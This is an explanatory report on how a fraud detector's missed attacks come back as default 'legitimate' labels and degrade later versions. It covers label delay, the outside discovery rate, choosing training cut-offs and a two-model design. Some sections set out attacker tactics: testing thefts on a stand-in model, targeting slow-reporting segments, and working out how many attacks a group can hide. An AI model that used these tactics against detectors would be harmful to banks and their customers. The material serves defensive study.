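# When a detector's missed attacks become its training labels: how the feedback loop works and how to stop it

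## How a missed attack becomes a benign label

A detector is a model that scores cases and flags those that appear harmful. Banks use detectors to stop fraudulent payments, and email providers use them to catch spam. AI developers use a similar model, called a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during training, with lower scores for bad ones. To train most detectors, engineers collect past cases, label each one (for example, as "fraud" or "legitimate") and fit the model so that its scores match the labels. Every few weeks or months, they retrain it by repeating the process with newer cases.

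Suppose a thief uses a customer's online banking password to send €900 to an account the thief controls. The thief has looked at the customer's past payments and picks an amount and a time of day that fit them. Version 1 of the bank's fraud model scores the transfer 0.35 on a scale from 0 (legitimate) to 1 (fraud). The bank holds only transfers that score at or above a threshold of 0.5, so this one goes through. The customer doesn't read the statement closely and never reports the transfer. At the end of the month, the bank's database lists it as legitimate, along with many genuine transfers.

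Engineers then train version 2 on that database. One mislabeled row hardly changes a model, but the thief has made a few dozen such transfers from several accounts. Next month the thief tries to transfer €1,500. Version 1 would have scored that transfer at 0.55, and the bank would have held it. Version 2 was trained on data in which similar transfers are labeled legitimate, so it scores this one at 0.40 and the bank lets it through.

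The numbers here are invented, but Paladini, Monti and colleagues built and ran the same scheme in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), against fraud models trained on an Italian bank's transfers. Their attacker trains a stand-in for the bank's model and tries each planned theft on it first, lowering the amount until the stand-in lets it pass. After the thefts go through, the attacker waits for the bank to retrain its model and then raises the amounts. The thefts also enter the victim's payment history, which the bank's model compares with each new transfer.

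A harmful case that the detector doesn't flag is a false negative. If somebody made or chose the case to look harmless, it is a missed attack. Recall is the share of all attacks that the detector catches. If thieves attempt 100 transfers and a bank's detector flags 80 of them, true recall is 80%. But the bank can only count the frauds it knows about, so if customers report 10 of the 20 misses, measured recall is 80 out of 90, or 89%. The outside discovery rate, c, is the share of missed attacks whose true label reaches the bank from a source other than the detector in time for the next training. In this example, c is 10 out of 20, or 0.5.

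### The loop in five steps

1. An attacker makes a harmful case look harmless, or picks one that already does.
2. The detector misses it: the score falls below the threshold and the case passes.
3. The case gets a default benign label. Nothing has marked it as harmful by the time of the next training, so the database lists it as benign, though nobody checked.
4. Engineers retrain the detector on data that include the case.
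5. The new version gives lower scores to similar cases, so the next attack gets past it more easily.

Most of this happens to any detector that faces attackers. Only the third step is a mistake in the records. If the customer had called the bank in time, the transfer would have entered the training data as fraud, and version 2 would have had a correctly labeled example of well-disguised fraud to train on. How large c must be for the error to correct itself requires a separate calculation.

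### Four routes to a benign label

In the shortest route, the detector passes a case and software copies that verdict into the training data as the label, with no person involved. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on business data, contains a close example. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had to work out which of a delivery platform's couriers were stealing orders, from a group of 308 whom the platform's risk engine had warned but not deactivated in the second half of the year. Following a hint in its instructions, the agent learned from the couriers whom the engine had warned in the first half. It labeled a courier a thief if the engine had deactivated them or staff had confirmed a theft. A thief whom the engine had not deactivated and nobody had investigated would therefore be labeled honest.

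The agent's models scored 0.932 on AUC, which measures how well a model ranks thieves above honest couriers, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But the labels came from what the engine and the staff had already decided, so the score measures agreement with those decisions. *Argo-Bench* calls this history of decisions "reliable in one direction only", and the agent admitted in its own note that the labels were proxies.

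Card companies mostly rely on complaints to label fraud. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank files a chargeback, a demand to reverse it, and the chargeback becomes the fraud label. A payment without one counts as legitimate. Dhama (2026), in *Fraud Type Decomposition and the Observation-Mechanism Taxonomy*, illustrates this with made-up but plausible rates for purchases on stolen cards. The fraud model lets 60% through, victims report 75% of those, and 85% of the reports become chargebacks in time. Out of 100 such purchases, the bank declines 40, labels 38 as fraud after chargebacks, and trains on the other 22 as legitimate, so c is about 0.64.

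Some frauds have nobody to report them at first. One of Dhama's examples is a synthetic identity, which is a made-up person. Criminals make fifty small purchases in that person's name over six months to build up credit, and there is no victim until they take the money.

A complaint that arrives after retraining also comes too late to correct the label that the new version learned from. The time between a case and the arrival of its true label is the label delay, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts at days or weeks for card fraud. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes accounts that were missing from a platform's list of known fraudsters on the day of a test. Many were missing because the list lagged behind the fraud, and the platform banned them in later fraud cases.

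Bank investigators mostly look at payments the detector has flagged. In the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, investigators call the cardholder about an alert, label the payment genuine or fraudulent, and return the label to the system. They have time for only a few alerts a day. They typically check all the recent payments on a compromised card, so one alert can expose fraud the detector missed earlier on that card, but this check doesn't happen if the thief never sets off an alert.

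*The Cost of Success* (Warmerdam, 2020) gives a fictional but believable example of where this leads. A very accurate model directs a fraud team to the easy cases, and the team's findings become the new training data. The hard cases then get harder to find, even though everyone involved is promoted. The US tax agency aims most audits at returns with high risk scores, but it keeps the results of those audits out of the risk model's training data, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). It trains the model on a separate random sample of about 15,000 returns a year.

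Sometimes a person does review a case, and the attacker fools that person too. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) reproduces a complaint from a credit card customer who had disputed a charge from an unknown company. The bank removed the charge but later ruled it valid, because the seller could show that a parcel had gone to the customer's address. The customer says someone had pulled the parcel off the truck and forged a signature for it.

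This is one person's account, and the bank may have had reasons that the complaint leaves out. If the customer is right, though, the bank has labeled a fraud "legitimate" and recorded that staff investigated it. Because somebody checked the case, this isn't a default benign label, but it does the same harm in training. It is also harder to find and remove, since an engineer looking for unchecked labels will skip it.

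### Four problems that look similar

Random labelling error also puts frauds into the training data as legitimate. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on labels made by AI, describes the textbook version as a coin flip in which each case's chance of a wrong label depends only on its true status and perhaps its broad group. Errors in the feedback loop, however, are selective, because they fall on the attacks that look benign to the detector.

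The difference matters a lot even when the error rates are equal. Suppose a bank's records hold 1,000 frauds, 100 each of ten kinds. If clerks mislabel one in ten frauds at random, about 90 of each kind keep the right label, and the model can still learn all ten kinds. If the detector misses all 100 of one kind and nobody reports them, the error rate is again 10%, but the model has no correctly labeled example of that kind. A low overall error rate therefore doesn't show that the model can learn every kind of fraud.

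Security researchers distinguish evasion, in which an attacker crafts a case that a finished model gets wrong, from poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training examples to make the next model worse, for instance by changing "fraud" to "legitimate" in a database. Some published defences assume that the attacker controls the labels. The thief in this loop does not, and Paladini and colleagues give their attacker no influence over labels because the bank's own system assigns them.

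A fraudulent transfer is an evasion attack when it gets past the detector, and it becomes a poisoning attack once it is in the training data with the wrong label. The thief poisons the next version of the detector even if they only want the money and have never heard of retraining. Locking down the database doesn't help against this. Paladini and colleagues argue that filters that throw out unusual training examples don't help either, because the thief builds each transfer to resemble the victim's normal payments.

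Drift is easier to rule out. It is a change over time in the cases, in the share of them that is harmful, or in what the harmful ones look like. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) describes the ordinary sort, in which customers' habits evolve. A model trained on last year's habits gets worse even if nobody changes it, and the usual remedy is to retrain it on fresh, correctly labelled cases. In the feedback loop, retraining makes the model worse. An engineer who has kept an old version can test it alongside the new one on recent attacks with verified labels. Under drift alone, the old version should do worse. If it does better, false benign labels are a likely reason. Drift and the loop can occur together, since thieves who change their methods cause drift and also start the loop.

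The last of the four concerns false alarms (false positives) rather than missed attacks. When a bank blocks a payment or refuses an application, it never finds out what would have happened. Dhama (2026) points out in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* that a declined card transaction generates no label. If the bank stopped a legitimate case, the data won't show that it was a false alarm.

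Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) measured what happens when engineers reuse such blocked cases as examples of fraud, which they call common practice in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*. They used more than 500,000 account applications to a large bank, about 1% of them fraudulent, and trained models in four rounds, moving forward a month each time. In each round they set the threshold to flag 5% of legitimate applicants. The rate stayed at 5% when measured with the labels the bank would see, but with the true labels, the share of legitimate older applicants flagged rose from 8% to 30%.

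That experiment assumes that every passed application is eventually revealed as fraudulent or legitimate. The missed-attack loop starts when that assumption fails. A bank can easily have both problems, in which case it trains the detector on blocked cases as fraud and passed cases as legitimate. The detector is then learning from its own decisions, and it will score very well on any test that uses the same labels.

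### Selective labels and one-sided feedback

Researchers have studied both gaps, often under the same names, so the name alone may not show which gap a paper is about. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart disease, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. A closely related problem, known in medicine since at least the 1980s as verification bias, arises when doctors confirm a disease only in the patients they chose for the definitive test. One-sided feedback is a narrower problem in which the true label is available only for cases the model predicted to be positive.

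In much of this work, the missing labels are for cases that were refused or blocked. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) gives bail, loans and hiring as examples of selective labels. A court that denies bail can't observe whether the defendant would have come back, and a bank that turns down a loan can't observe whether the borrower would have defaulted. Pombal and colleagues use the term for blocked account applications. Work on one-sided feedback describes the same gap. In *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020), the bank learns about repayment only from loans it approved, and in *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (Sculley, 2007), users never open the mail that the filter has marked as spam.

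In other papers, the unlabeled cases are the ones that were passed, which include any missed attacks. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) considers doctors who order a laboratory test for only some patients, so the untested patients have no true label. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) considers a company that investigates suspicious card payments and gets no immediate information about the payments it lets through.

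"Apple tasting" is an older name for one-sided feedback, and it has the same ambiguity. Grant and Leslie describe a packing-plant worker who bites into the apples that look rotten and sends the good-looking ones out untested. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), a shopper eats the apples that look good and learns nothing about the rest. In both examples, the learner sees the true label only after predicting 1, but 1 means "bad" in the packing plant and "good" at the market. The quickest way for someone who runs a detector to check any such paper is to see what a positive prediction leads to. If it leads to an investigation, the passed cases lack labels, whereas if it leads to approval or delivery, the blocked cases lack them.

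It also matters what goes into the empty cell. Chen and colleagues record a missing label as missing. Chang and Wiens study the practice of recording it as negative, which they write as

ỹ = y × t

where y is the patient's true condition (1 for ill, 0 for healthy), t is 1 if the patient had the test and 0 if not, and ỹ is the label that goes into the training data. An ill patient whom nobody tests gets 1 × 0 = 0, which means healthy. If t stands for a complaint or an investigation instead of a laboratory test, this is the default benign label.

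If a bank stored "unknown" instead of "legitimate", it would remove the false label but still lack the true one. Jiang and colleagues prove that missing labels alone can keep a model wrong. In their example, a model learns only from the cases it predicted to be positive, and one early estimate for a small group happens to fall below the cut-off. The model then gets no more labels from that group, so it can't correct the estimate. Their main example is lending, but the same can happen to a fraud detector that learns only from the cases it flags for investigation. If it scores one kind of fraud too low, investigators never see those cases.

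## Finding which labels arrive late or never, and choosing how long to wait

Each time a bank retrains its detector, some frauds it missed haven't been labeled as fraud yet, and others never will be. Waiting longer before training helps with the late labels but not the missing ones. To count both kinds, an engineer has to follow frauds from the payment to the training data and record how many drop out along the way.

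### Where 10,000 frauds go

Dhama, a researcher at Mastercard, works through such a count for a card payment network, a company that passes payments between a shop's bank and a cardholder's bank. A fraud has to get through four stages to become a correct label. First, the network or the cardholder's bank has to approve the payment at authorization, because a declined payment never gets a label. Second, somebody has to report the fraud, which may not happen if the cardholder doesn't notice it, the amount is below the bank's reporting threshold, or the bank is short of staff. Third, the report has to arrive before the next training. Fourth, whoever records it has to code it as fraud and not as, say, a mistake by the shop.

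Dhama's example is a network that handles a million transactions in a month, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. The numbers are illustrative, not measured.

| Stage | Frauds lost | Frauds left | What the training data contain | Does waiting help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | 4,000 declined | 6,000 | No outcome | No |
| Reporting | 2,000 never reported | 4,000 | "Legitimate" | No |
| Delay | 1,500 with the report still on its way | 2,500 | "Legitimate" until the report arrives | Yes |
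| Coding | About 200 with a wrong code | About 2,300 | Various errors, including "legitimate" | Not usually |

The 4,000 declined payments are blocked cases, so they don't add false benign labels. If the network treats silence as proof that a payment was legitimate, at least 3,500 of the 6,000 frauds it approved, or 58%, go into the training data with a default benign label. Some of the 200 coding errors add to that number. The outside discovery rate, c, is 2,500 out of 6,000, or about 0.42.

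Dhama's other illustration, for purchases on stolen cards, gave a c of about 0.64. The two values differ only because the illustrations assume different rates, so neither is a good estimate for a particular bank.

The missing labels also distort the statistics that managers look at. A model trained on these data would learn from about 2,300 frauds among roughly 960,000 approved transactions, a fraud rate of 0.24% when the true rate is 1%. Measured recall would also be too high. The detector stopped 4,000 of 10,000 frauds, so true recall is 40%. If the network knew that all 4,000 declines were correct but counted only the 2,500 misses reported to it, it would measure recall as 62%.

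Some of these counts are much easier to get than others. The network logs every approval and decline. It can measure delay by comparing the date of each payment with the date its fraud label arrived, if somebody stored the label's date. The 2,000 unreported frauds are hard to count because they look exactly like legitimate payments in the bank's records. To estimate how many there are, someone has to check payments that nobody complained about, for instance in a random audit. Dhama points out that even calling a payment "never reported" requires a judgment about when to stop waiting.

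### Five ways a fraud gets its label

A single count for all fraud can hide differences between types, because different people label different types. In the paper on fraud types, Dhama sorts the payment industry's 30 or more types into five classes by how the label arises.

1. A victim reports the fraud. Somebody uses a stolen card or takes over an account, the cardholder disputes the charge, and a chargeback follows some weeks later. The count of 10,000 frauds describes this class.
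2. The cardholder is the fraudster. They buy something, keep it, and then dispute the charge to get their money back. A label does arrive, but it describes a genuine purchase as a theft.
3. The label is deferred. Criminals build up an account for months before they exploit it, and there is nothing to report until they do.
4. The merchant is the fraudster, for example by running a shop that exists only on paper. Cardholders' disputes don't produce the label here. It comes from monitoring by the merchant's own bank, known as the acquirer.
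5. The victim makes the payment. A scammer posing as a romantic partner or an investment adviser persuades someone to send money from their own account, on their own device.

The third class is the worst for a detector that learns from its own traffic. It includes the purchases by made-up people described earlier, which end in a "bust-out", in which the criminals spend up to the credit limit and disappear. The label arrives only when the lender writes off the debt. Until then c is zero, so if the build-up takes six months, it makes no difference whether the cut-off is 30, 60 or 90 days.

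The detector learns from purchases during the build-up that accounts with this kind of history are safe, even though "legitimate" is arguably the right label for them, since the criminals may well have paid. When the write-off finally comes, the bank has to go back and mark the account's earlier purchases, or the detector will keep learning that such accounts are safe. Dhama also proves, within the model's assumptions, that no detector that looks at one account at a time can do better than guessing during the build-up. A detector has to look for links between accounts, which become easier to find as the ring grows.

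Payments that victims make themselves are difficult for a related reason. The bank sees its own customer sending money on purpose from the usual device. Dhama shows that if scam payments and ordinary payments have the same features, a detector using only those features is again no better than guessing. False disputes cause the opposite error by adding too many fraud labels to the data, which can make a detector too strict but doesn't start the missed-attack loop.

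Teams should therefore calculate c separately for each class where possible. Suppose a bank misses 900 purchases on stolen cards, with a c of 0.64, and 100 purchases by made-up people, with a c of zero. The overall c of 0.58 looks tolerable, even though the bank has no correct labels for the second group.

### How long labels take

Published measurements of label delay differ widely, mainly because they time different things. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2022) measured the time from the first fraud on a card to the card being blocked, in a working fraud detection system. Only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days.

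In *TRIDENT-Seq*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at the payments company Ant International measured how long fraud reports took to arrive. They looked at transactions from April and May 2026 that banks later reported as fraud or that led to a fraud chargeback.

| Days after the payment | Share of the reports that had arrived |
|---|---|
| 30 | 65.5% |
| 60 | 85.7% |
| 90 | 93.9% |
| 120 | 98.3% |

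It took 95 days for 95% of the reports to come in, and 135 days for 99%.

So the first study suggests waiting about ten days and the second about three months. These findings don't conflict, because card blocks usually follow an investigator's call to the cardholder, and investigators mostly call about payments that the detector has flagged. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difference for online commerce in general. Investigations take minutes to days, while outside reports of fraud take days to weeks.

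The detector didn't flag a missed attack, so the label usually has to come from a slower source. The Ant figures are therefore the better guide here. Nguyen and colleagues note that most studies in the field assume a delay of a week to ten days, then treat every label as known. If Ant had done the same, its training data would have lacked more than a third of the eventual fraud reports.

Even the slower curve is probably too optimistic, because it leaves out frauds that were reported later or never. Han and colleagues counted only labels that had arrived by October 26, 148 days after the end of May. April payments had about a month longer to be reported, and their labels took 148 days to reach 99%, compared with 124 for May. May's shorter follow-up may account for some of that difference. "98.3% after 120 days" therefore means 98.3% of the frauds reported by October 26, which could be a much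 smaller share of all the frauds that got through.

A bank can draw its own curve in the same way. It needs the arrival date of every fraud label and a month of payments old enough for nearly all reports to be in. If it uses last month's payments, only the quick reports will have arrived, so the curve will reach 100% within weeks and the bank will wrongly conclude that it hardly needs to wait.

For card payments, the wait for labels can end at the deadline that card issuers set for chargebacks, as Tax and colleagues point out, because no further chargeback can change the label after that. But the label can still be wrong if the cardholder never noticed the fraud.

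### Choosing a training cut-off

The training cut-off is the minimum age a case must reach before engineers add it to the training data. If the cut-off is short, many recent frauds are still labeled legitimate, but if it is long, the data contain no examples of the newest attacks. Both errors cost money, and changing the cut-off reduces one only by increasing the other.

Training on older data made fraud detection less accurate in an experiment by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*. They used two datasets, which together held more than 75 million online card transactions by European cardholders. One model trained on everything from the past week with every label filled in, which no bank could do in practice. Another trained on about the same amount of data from a week earlier. Each day, both models picked the riskiest payments for investigators who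 could check 100 cards. In the 2014–2015 data, 63% of the first model's picks were fraud, compared with 57% of the second's. In the 2013 data, the figures were 58% and 50%. A one-week lag therefore lowered the share of picks that were fraud by six to eight percentage points, and collecting slow fraud reports takes many times longer than a week.

Malware scanners have the same problem, but the delay comes from a queue rather than from customers. In *Towards more realistic evaluations*, Botacin and Gomes (2025) used DREBIN, a well-known collection of harmless and malicious Android apps. They sorted the apps by the date each was first seen and fed them to a detector in 250 batches of 500. The detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and they retrained it whenever a monitoring program found signs of drift. In the idealized version, correct labels were available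 immediately. In the realistic version, labels were delayed because apps had to queue for a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs an app to see what it does.

Botacin and Gomes measured the result as "exposure", which adds one for every batch period in which the detector misses a given malicious app. An app missed for three periods adds three, whereas ordinary recall would count it as one miss. Delayed labels raised exposure by about 50% on average and by up to 75%. All the detectors compared had false alarm rates below 1%, and each result was an average of ten runs.

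*Towards more realistic evaluations* also tested provisional labels from a second, faster classifier, which were replaced once the sandbox gave its verdict. These helped, but it's hard to say how much, because the abstract gives the reduction as "to only 30% of the original value", whereas the list of findings gives a reduction of about 30%, which is a much smaller effect. The study assumes that the sandbox eventually corrects every wrong label, so it doesn't measure the harm done by false labels that stay in the data, only the harm done by late ones. If the sandbox never analyzed some of the apps, their provisional labels would become permanent.

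In Dhama's example, 6,000 frauds a month get past the detector. People eventually report 4,000 of them and never report the other 2,000. Suppose the reports arrive at the speed measured at Ant. The table compares two cut-offs, using the youngest payments each one lets in.

| | Payments at least 30 days old | Payments at least 90 days old |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds with a report by now | 2,621 | 3,757 |
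| Labeled legitimate because the report is late | 1,379 | 243 |
| Labeled legitimate because nobody will report them | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of the 6,000 labeled legitimate | 56% | 37% |
| Data on an attack that began 60 days ago | 30 days' worth | None |

Waiting 60 days longer removes more than 1,100 false benign labels. Another 30 days after that would remove fewer than 200 and lower the share only from 37% to 34%. The share can't fall below 33% however long the bank waits, because nobody reports 2,000 of the frauds.

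The last row of the table matters as much as the others. Suppose thieves found a new method 60 days ago and have since got 20 payments a day past the detector. With the 30-day cut-off, the training data include 600 of these payments. If people report them at the same rate and speed as other frauds, about 300 are now labelled as fraud and about 300 as legitimate. A group with half its payments labelled as fraud still stands out when the usual rate is 1%, so the new version of the detector can learn that the method is dangerous. This works less well if many genuine payments look the same.

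With the 90-day cut-off, the new version has no examples of the method to train on and won't get any for another month, but it also isn't trained to treat the method as safe. The better cut-off therefore depends on how quickly people report this type of fraud. If only 12 of the 600 payments had a fraud label by now, the short cut-off would mostly train the detector to treat the new method as harmless.

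Dhama offers a formula for the wait. If a constant fraction λ of the outstanding labels arrives each day, the share still missing after t days is e^(−λt). Let ζ be the difference in fraud rate between payments without labels and payments with them, and let ε be the largest error that the bank will accept. The error shrinks as the labels come in, and it reaches ε when ζ × e^(−λt) = ε. Solving for t gives

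t = (1/λ) × ln(ζ/ε)

For a typical card network, Dhama sets λ at 0.03 per day, ζ at 5 percentage points and ε at half a point, which gives a wait of 33.3 × ln(10), or about 77 days. Dhama adds that industry experience suggests 90 to 120 days, but gives no data for this.

The arrival rate, at least, looks realistic. At 3% a day, 59% of labels would be in after 30 days and 93% after 90, not far from the 66% and 94% at Ant. The other two inputs are assumptions, and the answer is sensitive to them: a bank willing to accept an error of one point instead of half a point would wait 54 days. The formula also has no term for new attacks, so it gives the wait needed for good labels and not the best wait overall. If fraud changes ten times as fast, Dhama suggests a compromise of 35 to 50 days and calls even that too stale. (Dhama's own correction for missing labels is meant to cut the wait to two weeks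 or less.)

For instant bank transfers, which have no chargeback system, the same formula gives 358 days. Dhama assumes that people report only 20% of these frauds and that half of the labels take more than 139 days to arrive. A model trained only on data that old can't keep up with new scams. Dhama concludes that detectors for such payments can't rely on labels and need other methods, such as looking for unusual behavior.

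### One model for recent feedback, another for settled labels

A bank can set different waiting times for different labels. Investigators return some labels within a day, and it would be wasteful to hold those back for three months. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues call this exchange between the detector and investigators the alert-feedback interaction. All other payments get their labels later, either through a dispute or by default after a set number of days.

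Pooling both kinds of label in one training set leaves the feedback with little influence. The few thousand feedback labels are recent and include a high share of frauds, because the detector chose which cards to check. The millions of settled labels are older, and only about 0.2% of them are frauds.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore train two models. One learns only from feedback, the other only from settled labels, and the detector's score for a payment is a weighted average of the two:

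score = α × (feedback model's score) + (1 − α) × (settled-label model's score)

They set α at 0.5. They also tried adjusting it daily based on which model had done better the day before, but this didn't beat a plain average.

In the main experiment, the settled labels arrived after seven days. On the 2014–2015 data, 77% of the payments flagged by the combined detector were fraud, compared with 73% for the feedback model alone and 61% for a single model trained on the pooled labels. But the feedback model was the worst at ranking ordinary payments, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.94 for the combination, presumably because it was trained on hardly any. With a 15-day delay, 38% of the cards the combined detector sent to investigators had fraud, compared with 25% for the pooled model and 23% for a model that was never updated.

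The combination also coped better with sudden change. The researchers joined months of data that were not consecutive, so that customers' and thieves' habits changed abruptly. The share of checked cards that turned out to be fraudulent fell by 7.7% for the combined detector and by 12.5% for the model that used only settled labels.

Giving more weight to the kinds of payment that investigators rarely check, a standard correction for feedback that isn't a fair sample of all payments, made the feedback model worse in tests by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues. The share of frauds among its alerts dropped from 73% to 68% in one dataset and from 73% to 59% in the other. Their explanation is that the payments most likely to be checked are also the most likely to be fraud, so the correction gives less weight to the most useful examples.

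The method helps less with missed attacks than its results suggest. It gets correct labels into training quickly for attacks that the detector already flags, but an attack that the detector misses usually goes into the settled data, labeled benign by default if nobody disputes it. Suppose the settled-label model has learned to score such payments at 0.1, and the feedback model, which has never seen one, scores them at 0.3. The combined score is 0.2, so the detector lets the payment through.

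The experiment couldn't have revealed this problem because it measured how many alerts were right, not how many frauds raised no alert. It also supplied every settled label after the same delay of 7 or 15 days, so it had no slow reports like those at Ant. An engineer who adopts the method still has to choose a cut-off for the settled half.

Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) later added benign labels on purpose. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, they kept the two-model design for finding fraudulent cards, with 100 alerts a day. One of the strategies they compared labels some unchecked payments as genuine straight away. The argument is that fraud is so rare that these labels will almost always be right. With a fraud rate of 0.2%, a random draw of 1,000 payments would contain about two frauds.

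That is a fair argument about the error rate, but the errors aren't spread evenly. Investigators have already removed the frauds that the detector recognized, so the two that remain are likely to be ones it missed. The harm is small if the payments are a random draw, but it would be greater if engineers picked the payments with the lowest scores, because those include any attack that fools the detector completely.

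### Why attackers gain where labels are slow

Fraud labels take longer to arrive in some parts of a payment network than in others. Dhama lists cross-border payments with long dispute procedures, types of shop with slow chargebacks, and banks with slow reporting systems. A thief who knows about these differences can target the slow parts without knowing anything about the fraud model, and information about how long disputes take is much easier to get than a bank's software.

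Suppose half of the missed frauds are domestic and half are cross-border. By the time the bank retrains, 90% of the domestic frauds have a fraud label but only 30% of the cross-border ones do, for an overall share of 60%. If the thieves then switch entirely to cross-border fraud, the overall share drops to 30%, even though labels arrive no more slowly for either type. The other 70% of missed frauds go into training as legitimate, and all of them are the type that the thieves intend to keep using.

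Uneven delay makes fraud estimates less certain even if the thieves don't change their behavior. To estimate how much fraud there is, a statistician can give each labeled fraud extra weight to account for similar ones whose labels haven't arrived. If 60% of labels had arrived for both types of payment, each labeled fraud would count as 1/0.6, or about 1.7 frauds. In the uneven case, a domestic fraud counts as 1.1 and a cross-border one as 3.3, for an average of 2.2. The estimate's uncertainty grows with that average, so the bank would need about a third more data to be equally sure of the result. Dhama proves that, for the same average share of labels, uneven delay is always worse than even delay.

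Slow labels also make the move hard to detect while it is happening. Tax and colleagues explain that until labels arrive, a company can notice a new kind of fraud only if the payments themselves start to look different. If a thief copies customers' normal payments, the company has very little to notice, and the first warning is the first batch of complaints. In a slow part of the network, one or two new versions of the detector may have gone live by then.

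Dhama's argument is theoretical, and it assumes an attacker who studies the delays. But thieves may well come to exploit the delays by trial and error. According to Tax and colleagues, fraudsters tend to do more of what goes undetected and less of what gets caught. Frauds with slow labels go undetected for longer, so thieves who repeat whatever worked last month will drift towards them.

A bank should therefore draw a separate delay curve for each country, type of shop and reporting bank, as far as it has the data. A network-wide average can look fine while one part of the network supplies mostly false labels. The cut-off can then differ by group, perhaps 60 days for domestic card payments and 120 for cross-border ones. A group with only a handful of frauds can't give a reliable curve. Dhama's example is a regional bank with 500 transactions a month that seems to report only 15% of its frauds,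 when the network average is 60%. With so little data, the 15% may be mostly chance. Dhama suggests blending the bank's figure with the average, which gives 45% here, and relying more on the bank's own record as it grows.

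## Working out whether the error persists or corrects itself

Some missed frauds keep their default benign label however long a bank waits. These wrong labels do lasting harm only if there are enough of them to stop the next version of the detector from flagging similar cases. A small model can illustrate how many is enough. I invented it for this report, and it leaves out a lot.

### One group, two outcomes

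In a group of cases that look alike to the detector, such as evening transfers of about €900 to a new payee, a share p are attacks. Each month, engineers retrain the detector on that month's cases, and the new version flags the whole group if at least a share t of the group's cases are labelled harmful. Investigators review every flagged case and label it correctly. If the detector doesn't flag the group, all its cases pass, and outsiders discover a share c of the attacks before the next retraining. The other attacks get the default benign label.

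When the detector already flags the group, the training data show the true harmful share, p, so it keeps flagging the group as long as p is at least t. When it doesn't flag the group, the data show a share of only c × p. It therefore keeps missing the group as long as c × p is less than t, or

c < t/p

Suppose the group has 100 attacks and 100 benign cases a month, so p is 0.5, and suppose t is 0.2. The critical value of c is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

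| State of the group this month | Attacks with a harmful label | Harmful share in the data | Next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, c = 0.3 | 30 | 0.15 | Missed |
| Missed, c = 0.5 | 50 | 0.25 | Flagged |
| Flagged, any c | 100 | 0.50 | Flagged |

At c = 0.3, whether the detector flags a group depends on whether it was already flagging it. Two banks with the same software, customers and thieves could get different results for years because only one of them happened to flag the group at the start. A temporary rise in c can also change the result. If a news story makes customers check their statements and c rises to 0.6 for a month, the share in the data rises to 0.30 and the detector starts flagging the group. It keeps flagging the group after c falls back to 0.3, because investigators now supply the labels.

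Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, point out that under one-sided feedback, a positive prediction also reveals what would have happened under a negative one. The next review therefore corrects the detector if it wrongly flagged a group, but if it wrongly passed one, the correction has to come from outside the feedback loop.

The same inequality gives the share of attacks that a missed group needs before it comes to light, which is t/c. In Dhama's count of 10,000 frauds, c was about 0.42. With t at 0.2, the detector would go on missing any group in which fewer than 48% of cases are attacks. For purchases by made-up people, where c is zero until the lender writes off the debt, no share is high enough. (A random audit helps because it finds attacks nobody reported, which has the same effect as raising c.)

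If engineers train on all past data instead of just the latest month, an improvement in c takes longer to work. If the bank in the example raised c to 0.5 after a year at 0.3, the group's overall share would take another 12 months to reach 0.2, unless somebody corrected the old labels.

### How many attacks a group can hide

A thief who attacks more often raises p, which makes the group easier to notice. With c at 0.3 and 100 benign cases, the limit is 200 attacks a month. At that point 60 of the 300 cases have a harmful label, which is exactly 0.2. For B benign cases, the number of attacks that exposes the group is

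A = t × B / (c − t)

| c | Attacks a month that can stay hidden among 100 benign cases |
|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | Any number |
| 0.25 | 399 |
| 0.3 | 199 |
| 0.5 | 66 |
| 1 | 24 |

The first row is worrying because the share of attacks in the data could not rise above c, even if almost every case in the group were an attack, so it would never pass a threshold of 0.2. Even when customers report every fraud in time, a thief can get away with 24 attacks a month, because the bank has decided that a group with so few attacks isn't worth stopping.

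A patient thief gets more attacks through in the long run. A thief who makes 400 attacks in the first month gets all 400 through, but the share rises to 0.24 and the group is closed from then on. A thief who makes 100 a month passes that total in the fifth month and can continue. A thief in a hurry could instead spread the 400 attacks over four groups, each with 100 benign cases, and the share in each group would be 0.15. Thieves can also make more attacks using popular kinds of payment, since the limit grows in proportion to B.

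### When blocked cases drop out of training

So far, investigators have labeled every flagged case. Suppose the bank instead blocks flagged payments without checking them and leaves them out of the training data. Once the detector flags the group, the next month's training data contain no cases from it. A detector with no data on a group will often give it a score near the average for all payments, perhaps 1%, so the new version lets the group through again.

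With c at 0.5, the detector then catches the group every other month. Training on the latest three months would reduce the misses to one month in four, because old examples would stay in the data longer. With c at 0.3, one month's examples may still get the group flagged by chance, but once they drop out of the data, the detector misses the group indefinitely.

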